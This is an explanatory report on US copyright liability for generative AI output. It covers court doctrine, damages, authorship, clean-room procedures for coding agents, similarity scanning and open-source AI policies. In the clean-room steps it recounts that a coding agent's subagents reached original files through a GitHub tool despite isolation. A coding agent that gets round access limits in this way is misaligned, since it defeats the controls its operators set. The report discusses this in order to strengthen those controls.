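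Lawyers usually explain the volitional conduct doctrine with a photocopier. A shop makes the copies if its staff copy a book to order, but not if customers use a self-service machine. *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Goranin, 2025) examines how well these comparisons fit AI, and whether a jury deciding who caused the copying should consider a developer's precautions against it.

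In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning to a cable company's remote video recorder. The subscriber chose a programme and pressed record, so the subscriber made the copy. After the New York Times and the Chicago Tribune sued the AI search company Perplexity in December 2025, Perplexity relied on that case to argue that its system only carries out users' requests. Garhart doubted that this argument would get the claims dismissed early. A subscriber with a video recorder chooses a particular work, whereas Perplexity's user asks a question and the system selects the text. Perplexity also designed the system that collects articles and writes answers from them.

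A provider did win on this point in July 2026, in *Barkley v. Quizlet*. Quizlet runs a study website whose AI tools use models from OpenAI and Google. Students had uploaded a company's nursing-exam materials, and the tools turned them into study guides. According to Thompson Coburn's *Education Platform Liability in the AI Era* (2026), the court treated the AI as the user's tool, even though the AI produced the output.

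Quizlet resembles the owner of the photocopier, because the students supplied the originals. The freelance writer supplied only a premise, so the provider is more like a copy shop that is asked for "something about a pharmacist" and hands over a chapter of a novel from its own shelves. That shop could hardly say that the customer had made the copy. That argument is stronger for the provider if the user pastes in the chapter or works hard to get around a filter.

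The music publishers' suit over song lyrics may produce a ruling on whether a model's developer is liable for infringing outputs. In their *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that Anthropic engaged in volitional conduct when Claude reproduced lyrics. Anthropic replied in April that users cause any such outputs, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a late October hearing the judge complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue.

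The writer gains little from this dispute. Even if the provider made the copy that appeared on the screen, the writer made another by saving it.

### *Cox* and contributory infringement

A company that did not make a copy can still be liable for someone else's infringement. For more than 50 years, federal appeals courts held a defendant liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court appeared to abandon that test in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*).

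Cox sells internet access. Record companies had sent it more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and it cut off only a handful of them. A jury awarded $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously threw out the finding of contributory liability. Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) sets out the new rule, under which a provider must have intended its service to be used for infringement. An owner can show that intent in only two ways:

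- The provider induced the infringement, for example by advertising its service for that purpose.
- The service is "tailored to" infringement, which means that it has no substantial lawful use.

Both ways come from earlier cases. In 1984 the Court held that Sony was not liable for selling its Betamax video recorder, because people could use it lawfully, for instance to watch a broadcast later. In 2005 it held the file-sharing company Grokster liable because Grokster had sought users who wanted free music. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected that the majority had ruled out other theories of liability, such as aiding and abetting, without explaining why.

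A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so the novelist's contributory claim would probably fail. Suppose the novelist had warned the provider a year earlier that its chatbot was reproducing the chapter, and the provider did nothing. That would have been strong evidence under the old test, but Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) emphasises that knowing about infringement and failing to act is not enough for liability under *Cox*.

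The publishers suing Cohere drew the same conclusion and dropped their contributory claim. *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims in lawsuits* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) expected most other such claims to be dropped too. Judge Stein then dismissed the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to users' infringement, and refused to let two newspaper groups add new theories against Microsoft (*Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim*, Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026).

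Some contributory claims have survived. Minimax marketed its video generator, Hailuo AI, as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it with pictures of superheroes that belong to the big film studios. The judge held that this was enough to allege inducement, and also let the studios' direct claims over the outputs proceed, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026). The inducement theory has a precedent from 1911, when the Supreme Court held a film company liable for theatres' showings of its unlicensed *Ben Hur*, partly because it had advertised the film for that use.

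Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026) describes two less obvious claims that survived motions to dismiss, a stage at which plaintiffs don't yet have to prove anything. In *Nazemian v. NVIDIA*, authors targeted only the scripts in NVIDIA's model-building toolkit that allegedly downloaded a dataset containing pirated books, and the judge accepted that those scripts might have no lawful use. Copyright owners may now look for similarly narrow features in other AI products. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer had sent more than 100 takedown notices, and Twitter had allegedly ignored them all. The judge distinguished Twitter from Cox, which had at least tried to discourage infringement. That distinction looks weak, because the Supreme Court required proof of intent, not just indifference.

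*Cox* also makes the argument about volition more important. Six days before the decision, Garhart wrote that Perplexity could still face secondary liability even if it won completely on volition. *Cox* then greatly narrowed secondary liability. If courts decide that users make the copies, a copyright owner may have no good claim over outputs against the provider of a general-purpose chatbot, although claims over training and the model itself would remain.

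### Vicarious liability

A provider can also be vicariously liable, even if it did not know about the infringement. The defendant must have the right and ability to supervise the infringer and must profit directly from the infringement. The usual example is the owner of a venue where a band performs songs without permission.

The Supreme Court did not consider this doctrine in *Cox*. The appeals court had already rejected the claim, because subscribers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. The result in *Quizlet* depended on similar facts. Paying users could run the AI tools more often, but they got no extra access to the nursing materials.

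A provider that charges by the amount of text is in a weaker position. In October 2025 the judge in the lyrics case let a vicarious claim proceed on the allegation that Anthropic "is paid every time" someone requests lyrics and again when Claude supplies them (Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee rejects Anthropic's motion to dismiss parts of Concord Music's complaint* (2025)). Anthropic could answer that it would earn the same for non-infringing text of equal length. Music publishers included a vicarious claim in a separate suit over more than 20,000 songs in January 2026 but later dropped the claim, which Christopher Wieduwilt attributes to *Cox*. In November the judge dismissed that suit but allowed the publishers to try again, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

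### What the anthology's publisher would pay

Suppose the novelist claims the publisher's profits. The anthology contains ten stories of equal length and has sold 4,000 copies at $20. The novelist only has to prove the revenue of $80,000. The publisher then has to prove its costs, say $50,000, and show how much of the remaining $30,000 came from the other nine stories.

Dividing by length would give the novelist $3,000. But if the stolen chapter was the title story and the only one reviewers mentioned, a court might attribute half the profit to it and award $15,000. Courts have no formula for dividing profits. In *Sheldon v. Metro-Goldwyn* (1940), the Supreme Court approved an award of a fifth of a film's profits to the playwrights whose work the studio had copied, because the stars and the production had attracted much of the audience. The airline gave the story away, so it may have no profits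 to divide.

If the novelist chooses statutory damages instead, the amount depends largely on what the infringer knew:

| The publisher's state of mind | Statutory damages for the novel |
|---|---|
| It didn't know it was infringing and had no reason to | The court may go as low as $200 |
| Neither innocent nor wilful | $750 to $30,000 |
| Wilful, for example because it kept selling after the novelist sent proof | Up to $150,000 |

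These figures apply to each work infringed, so the 4,000 copies sold don't multiply the award. A company that published 50 generated stories copied from 50 different books would face 50 awards.

Innocence can therefore reduce the damages but not eliminate them, and it may be hard to prove. A defendant normally can't plead innocence if the published copies they had access to carried a copyright notice. In *Maverick Recording v. Harper* (2010), an appeals court refused the reduction to a woman who as a teenager had downloaded songs without notices, because the CDs sold in shops had them. The freelance writer has a better argument than someone who downloads a song, because the writer may not know which work the output copies.

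The novelist must register the copyright before suing. To claim statutory damages and legal fees, they must normally have registered before the infringement began or within three months of publication, according to Thompson Coburn. If they registered too late, the perhaps $3,000 they could get from the anthology would not pay for a lawsuit. Many programmers never register their code.

*Post University v. Learneo* shows how much the choice of claim can affect damages. The study website Course Hero had removed a university's copyright notices from course materials and added its own. In March 2026 a jury awarded $114.85 for infringing five registered works, which is too little to be a statutory award. The jury also awarded $75,375,000 for 3,015 violations of the rules on copyright management information, at $25,000 each. Claims under those rules don't require registration. But Course Hero had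 altered existing files, and after *Doe v. GitHub* an owner would struggle to show that a model did so when it output a passage without the author's name.

### When a provider promises to pay

A contract can shift the cost of a copyright claim to somebody else. In late 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic announced indemnities for business customers, promising to defend them against copyright claims over generated output and to pay the resulting costs. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who used the filters built into its products, and Google excluded anyone who set out to infringe. OpenAI excluded output that the customer had modified or combined with other products, which is a wide exclusion for programmers because they nearly always edit generated code and add it to a larger program. Providers revise these terms, so a customer's protection depends on the version in their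 own contract.

An indemnity also doesn't stop the copyright owner from suing the customer or asking a court to halt sales. It protects only the parties to the contract. If the freelance writer used a free personal account, the 2023 promises would not have covered the writer. The publisher and the airline had no contract with the provider.

### Who owns a story that copies nothing?

If the chatbot had instead given the writer a completely new story, nobody could sue the writer for copying, but the writer might not be able to stop others from copying it.

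The computer scientist Stephen Thaler sought to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his "Creativity Machine" as its author. The Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being". *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that on 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined, without comment, to hear his appeal. The appeals court's ruling therefore stands, but Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted* (2026) notes that the Supreme Court could still take up human authorship in a future case.

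Thaler's case was unusually simple because he said the machine had made the picture on its own, whereas most people who use AI contribute something. Since January 2025, the Copyright Office has held that prompts alone generally don't make the user an author, but that a person can own what they add by editing the output or by selecting and arranging it creatively. If the writer rewrote the second half of the story, they could own that half. Nobody has settled how much human work a program needs to qualify for copyright, a question Reed Smith raises about AI rewrites.

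*AI has no copyright?* (Guadamuz, 2026) cites figures that AI generates 75% of Google's new code and roughly 80% of OpenAI's. If AI-generated code had no copyright, much of a very profitable industry's code would be in the public domain. Guadamuz doubts that the law is as settled as people assume. Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that companies are documenting what their engineers contribute and relying more on trade secrets.

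Secrecy can't protect an AI rewrite of an open-source library once it is published. An open-source licence lets people copy code on certain conditions, but they don't need that permission if nobody owns the code. If a model wrote the whole library, users could ignore even the MIT licence's requirement to keep the copyright notice. Blanchard's later switch of chardet to 0BSD avoids this problem because 0BSD doesn't require users to keep the notice.

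Most rewrites will mix human-written and model-generated material. The maintainer may own the tests, the documentation and the functions they reworked by hand, and can license those. Users can't easily tell which lines they may copy freely unless the maintainer recorded who wrote what. They are safest assuming that the licence applies to everything.

### Code that nobody owns can still infringe

A generated text that has no copyright of its own may still not be free to use. The human-authorship rule only prevents anyone from acquiring new rights in what the machine added. It doesn't cancel the rights in an older work that the machine copied.

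Suppose a games company finds the pharmacist story on the airline's website, labelled "written by AI", and copies it into a game, believing it is in the public domain. The novelist could object, because every sentence comes from the novel, but the writer and the airline could not. Similarly, if an AI rewrite of an LGPL library kept protected parts of the original, the original programmers could still enforce the LGPL over those parts, even if nobody owned the rest.

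Guadamuz describes people who make the opposite mistake, announcing that they will copy popular AI videos because such works have no copyright. Guadamuz points out that the artists may have drawn the characters by hand before animating them with AI. Editing a generated text can also give a writer rights in it without making it lawful. If the freelance writer had added a new ending to the memorized chapter, they would still have infringed the novel's copyright, and under section 103(a) they might not own the ending either.

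## Which practices reduce the risk?

People who publish generated code or prose can lower their copyright risk by making copying less likely and by keeping evidence of how they produced the work in case a copyright owner sues. Replacing a particular program needs the most care, because its owner will know which two programs to compare.

### A procedure for code

Suppose a company wants a model to write a replacement for the program that telephones pharmacy patients. It should first ask whether it can use the original on the owner's terms. If it can't, these steps adapt the clean room to a coding agent, which can open files and run commands by itself.

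1. Write a specification from public documentation and observed behaviour. An employee reads the manual, runs the program with invented patients and notes what happens. If nobody opens the source code, none of its text can reach the specification, which weakens any claim of copying in fact. But the employee will still hear the telephone scripts, which are protected, and the licence may forbid this kind of study.

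2. Have a second person review the specification for copied expression. They delete the wording of the scripts and anything that describes the program's construction instead of its function. This makes substantial similarity less likely, but the reviewer can't settle doubtful cases such as the rule about proud patients.

3. Start the agent in an isolated workspace. Blanchard found that subagents stopped searching for his local copy of the old chardet once he had moved the new project to an unrelated folder. A separate machine that has never held the original is safer. Isolation limits access through the prompt, but the model may still remember the program from training.

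4. Block every other route to the original, for subagents as well as the main agent. Blanchard's subagents later got the old files through a tool that connected them to GitHub, so moving the folder made no difference. The company should turn off web access or restrict it to approved addresses, and make sure the agent can't install the original as a package. It can test the block by telling an agent to fetch the original, in a session that it then throws away. This step also limits access without undoing the model's training.

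5. Log every file the agent reads, together with its prompts, web requests and model version. A complete log supports a defence of independent creation. If the agent does open an old file, the log narrows the dispute to what it read. But no log can show what a model remembered as it wrote, and the owner's lawyers can demand to see the damaging entries too.

6. Scan the new program against the original. Someone outside the coding team should do this, since it requires the original's source code. A scan can reveal literal copying, one form of substantial similarity, while it is still cheap to remove. It is much worse at finding copied structure.

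7. Compare the architecture by hand. A reviewer lists the original's modules, the information they exchange and the order in which they work. As in *Altai*, the reviewer sets aside whatever function or convention dictates and looks for the rest in the new program. This covers nonliteral similarity, although a court may disagree with the reviewer. Feedback needs care as well. If the reviewer tells the agent how the original arranges its modules, even as something to avoid, the agent has learned what the earlier steps kept from it. It is safer to reject a module and have the agent write it again from the specification.

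8. Keep the records. In the United States an owner has three years to sue over an infringement, and each new sale can start another three years. The company therefore needs its files for at least three years after it stops selling the program. They are its evidence of independent creation, and a note of who edited what will help it claim copyright in its own contributions. Good records can't make an infringing program lawful.

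Reed Smith advises companies to assume that AI-assisted clean rooms will receive extra scrutiny. That scrutiny is most likely to focus on the model's training, which the clean-room steps don't change. Before choosing a model, someone outside the coding team can test whether each candidate remembers the original by giving it the opening lines of the original's files, and reject any model that reproduces what follows.

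A model can describe a program in one session and rewrite it in another. 12 Grams of Carbon's *Open source maintainers need an answer to AI clean rooms* says the legal theory that this removes the program's licence is untested. The article also offers programmers a countermeasure, the "Ship of Theseus" licence, which declares that anyone who uses AI to reproduce a program's function creates a derivative work, even if they worked only from the program's documentation or behaviour.

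A copyright owner can't change the legal definition of a derivative work by writing a broader one into a licence. In *Rimini*, the Ninth Circuit required a derivative work to incorporate some of the original's expression. A broader definition in a licence might have more force as a contract term against someone who accepted the licence in order to copy the code, for instance into a prompt. The article presents the licence mainly as a statement of intent. A company should still read the original's licence before starting the first step.

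### What similarity scanners measure

Most scanners look for matching runs of code. Blanchard used two tools. JPlag compares sequences of tokens, and Copydetect converts short runs of code into numbers and keeps a sample of those numbers as a fingerprint. Both report percentages, which are easy to misread.

Some matches reported by code-comparison tools are not evidence of copying. Copydetect reported a 10% match between two chardet files largely because both set several values to "False" at the start and exposed their results in the same routine way.

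A middling similarity score can also hide a close relationship. Chardet 3.0.0 was an ordinary update of version 2.3.0 that tidied up names and added Turkish support, among other changes. JPlag measured an average similarity of only 37% between the two versions, while Copydetect measured 72%. It would be wrong to infer from JPlag's figure that most of the program was new.

The amount of copied code is more useful as a percentage of the original program than of the new one, because *Altai* measures how important the copied material is to the owner's program. For example, if a generated program of 20,000 lines contains 200 lines from an original of 500 lines, the copied lines make up 1% of the new program but 40% of the original.

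Scanners are worst at detecting copied structure. If a model translates the pharmacy program into another programming language but keeps its twelve modules, a scanner may find no match.

JPlag and Copydetect also need two programs to compare, and most people who use generated code don't know which earlier program it might resemble. They need a service that searches a large index of public code instead. It can't find matches in private code, and it may credit the wrong project because programmers have long copied popular functions between projects. The practical use of the score is to choose which passages to review by hand.

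### Filters on a model's output

Some providers check generated code for matches with existing code before the user sees it. GitHub's Copilot has had an optional filter for this since 2022. It compares a suggestion and some of the surrounding code with public code on GitHub, and hides the suggestion if about 150 characters match. Turning the filter on has little downside for the user, and some indemnities have required it.

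The filter reduces literal copying of public code but misses much the same things as a scanner. The `days_left` function in the pharmacy program is about 60 characters long, so a match on that function alone would get through. This is harmless because nobody can own the function. But a match on the comment "The forgetful first, the proud last" alone would also get through, since it is even shorter, and that comment would be some of the best evidence that the model had copied the program.

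A tool that shows the matching project and its licence can be more useful than one that hides the matching code. A programmer who learns that a function came from an MIT-licensed project can keep it and add the required notice. They should still check where that project got the function.

### A shorter procedure for prose

A writer shouldn't name a particular book for the model to imitate. The name steers the model towards that book's characters and plot, and the saved prompt would be evidence of copying in fact. It is safer to ask, for example, for a story about a village pharmacist, although a model that has memorized the book might still reproduce part of it.

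The next step is to search for the draft's most distinctive phrases, in quotation marks, on the web and in a database of books. "As if daylight might correct the doctor's handwriting" is a good choice because two writers are unlikely to invent it separately, but "The church bell rang at noon" will match many unrelated texts. This search catches verbatim copying, one kind of substantial similarity, but misses paraphrases and books that aren't online.

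To catch close paraphrase, writers can compare the draft with every source they gave the model or the model retrieved, checking the order of the points, the examples and the jokes as well as the words. With fiction, there may be no source to compare. The writer can instead describe the plot to an editor, a librarian or another model, ask which books it resembles, and look at those books. Models sometimes invent titles, so their answers need checking. Finding no close match makes substantial similarity less likely but doesn't rule it out.

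Finally, the writer should save the prompts, raw output and later drafts. These records show which passages a person wrote, which matters for ownership. They may also help show that any infringement was innocent, which can reduce statutory damages. They are weak evidence of independent creation, because they can't show where the model got its text.

### Models trained on open data

A developer can avoid much of the copyright risk by training only on works in the public domain or under open licences. In 2025, the research group EleutherAI and its partners released Comma v0.1, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on the Common Pile, an 8-terabyte collection of such text. It performed about as well as Meta's similarly sized Llama 1 and Llama 2 models from 2023, but it is far behind the models that people now use to write whole programs.

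Open licences also have conditions. The QEMU project, which makes a program that imitates one computer on another, pointed out in its former AI policy that even if all the training code is open source, the licences will vary and some will be incompatible with the project's own (reproduced in Bonzini 2026, *docs/devel*). Repeating an MIT-licensed function in a model's output without its notice breaks the licence, even if the model's developer obtained the code openly.

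Mislabelled licences are harder to deal with. Someone may upload a novel they don't own and mark it as free to share, or paste copyleft code into a project and attach an MIT licence. The false label gives nobody any rights, because the person who applied it had no right to license the work that way. If one document in 10,000 had a false label, a collection of 100 million documents would contain 10,000 works that the developer had no permission to use, and duplicates could make some of them easy for a model to memorize.

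A developer may also start with clean data and then train the model further on text from an ordinary chatbot, which could include passages the chatbot memorized. A customer paying for a clean model should therefore ask about every stage of training.

These models are still useful when independence matters more than ability. If the developer has kept the original work out of the training data, such a model can serve as the clean team, or its output can serve as the kind of evidence that Davidian's microcode provided for NEC.

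### Can a model unlearn a book?

In a common approach to unlearning, the developer trains the finished model further to make it less likely to output passages from a particular work, while trying to preserve its other abilities.

Unlearning may stop a model from reproducing a passage without removing the passage from the model. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) tested models after unlearning, then again after compressing them by storing each weight less precisely, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. Before compression, the models that had kept their general abilities retained on average about a fifth of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. After strong compression, that share rose to more than four-fifths. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding them largely undid the change.

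Unlearning also requires the developer to find every copy and detailed summary of the work. If the developer removes only the exact sentences, the model may still reproduce the plot.

A developer who has received a complaint may reasonably use unlearning alongside a filter to make further copies less likely. Doing so doesn't remove liability for the original copying or for passages the model has already produced. Retraining the model without the work is more reliable but much more expensive.

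### What open-source projects allow

Volunteers who run open-source projects have to decide whether to accept generated code without knowing which model produced it or what that model was trained on. Their rules differ widely.

The NetBSD operating system project forbids developers to add "tainted code". Developers who add someone else's code must check its licence and confirm with the author that all of it is their own work. In 2024 the project extended the rule to code from language models, which it presumes to be tainted. Developers may add such code only with written approval from the core team. Hackaday's *NetBSD bans AI generated code from commits* (2024) explains that the model may have copied code with an incompatible licence.

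NetBSD's presumption is sensible as a project rule, because a model can't give the assurance that NetBSD expects from a human author. But it doesn't show that the code infringes copyright. A court would still require copied expression, whereas NetBSD can refuse code just because nobody knows where it came from. According to the catalogue Open Source Says No, the multiplayer game Veloren uses almost the same wording but doesn't include the option of approval.

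QEMU used to refuse all generated code. Its contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their work, and the project didn't see how anyone could do that for a model's output. In May 2026 the developer Paolo Bonzini proposed relaxing the ban. He argued that projects that accepted such code had avoided serious legal trouble so far, and that companies such as Red Hat considered the risk acceptable. The lack of serious trouble so far is weak evidence, since copyright owners may not have noticed any copying yet. Bonzini also admitted that volunteers lack a company's legal backing and that even an unfounded dispute would distract them for a long time.

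Bonzini proposed allowing AI where the project could easily remove the result later. His list covered tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Larger contributions would need a maintainer's agreement in advance. Another developer, Peter Maydell, objected that if the aim was to limit the damage from a tainted contribution, individual maintainers shouldn't be able to make exceptions. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer might recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was practically impossible. That is plausible for code that connects two parts of QEMU, but less so for a general algorithm that many programs contain.

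OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reports that QEMU adopted a policy in December 2026 that lets contributors submit generated code if they mark it with an "AI-used-for" label and take responsibility for it. The project has put off a decision on large changes. The label will help maintainers find the generated code if a copyright problem emerges, but it doesn't make copying less likely.

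The developers of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, voted on AI-assisted contributions in August. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) includes a proposed ban, whose supporters argued that Debian already refuses human-written work with an unclear copyright status and shouldn't make an exception for model output. The winning proposal neither endorses nor prohibits AI. It encourages disclosure without requiring it, takes no position on whether output derives from copyrighted works, and holds contributors responsible for what they submit. Pogorelec (2026), in *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, points out that relying on contributors is difficult because nothing in the output reveals when a model has reproduced restrictively licensed code.

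The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, have moved away from asking contributors to disclose AI use. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* told contributors to add an "Assisted-by" tag and required a human to certify each contribution's origin. In October the maintainers agreed to drop the tag, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, compared banning AI to banning text editors and said he expects contributors to understand what they are doing. His answer is reasonable for worries about quality but doesn't address copying, because a language model, unlike a text editor, can reproduce somebody else's program from memory.

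Maintainers still want the message accompanying a patch to explain how the contributor made it, as a passage quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) shows. Without permanent labels, the owner of a newer file may well find it harder to prove which lines are theirs. The blog goes too far in arguing that nobody will be able to tell which parts of Linux a human wrote, so the GPL will become unenforceable. The kernel contains decades of code that people wrote before language models existed.

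Copyright is only one of the reasons projects restrict AI. The Godot Foundation's *Changes to our Contribution Policies* (2026) gives a shortage of reviewers as the main reason for the game engine's new rules. Some projects have relaxed their bans. In November, Libreboot, which makes start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban with a policy of reducing generated code while allowing exceptions, according to Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026).

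### Matching the effort to the exposure

QEMU's distinction between code that is easy to remove and code that other things depend on is also useful outside open source. A company can correct a web page in minutes, but recalling a printed novel or a library used in thousands of products is much harder. Legal exposure also rises with the number of copies and with how closely the work follows a single original.

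| Exposure | Typical use | Proportionate controls |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A thank-you note, or a script that renames files on one computer | Don't name a work to imitate, and read the result before using it. |
| Medium | A published article or short story | Search distinctive phrases, compare the draft with its sources and save the drafts. |
| Medium | A new feature in a commercial program, or a patch for an open-source project | Turn on the output filter, scan the longer passages, record human edits and follow the project's rules. |
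| High | A novel with a large print run, or a script for a film | Use all the checks for prose, have an editor compare the plot with the closest earlier books, and get legal advice. |
| High | A replacement for a particular program, especially under a different licence | Follow all eight steps, test the model's memory of the original and get legal advice. Use a model trained without the original if one is good enough. |
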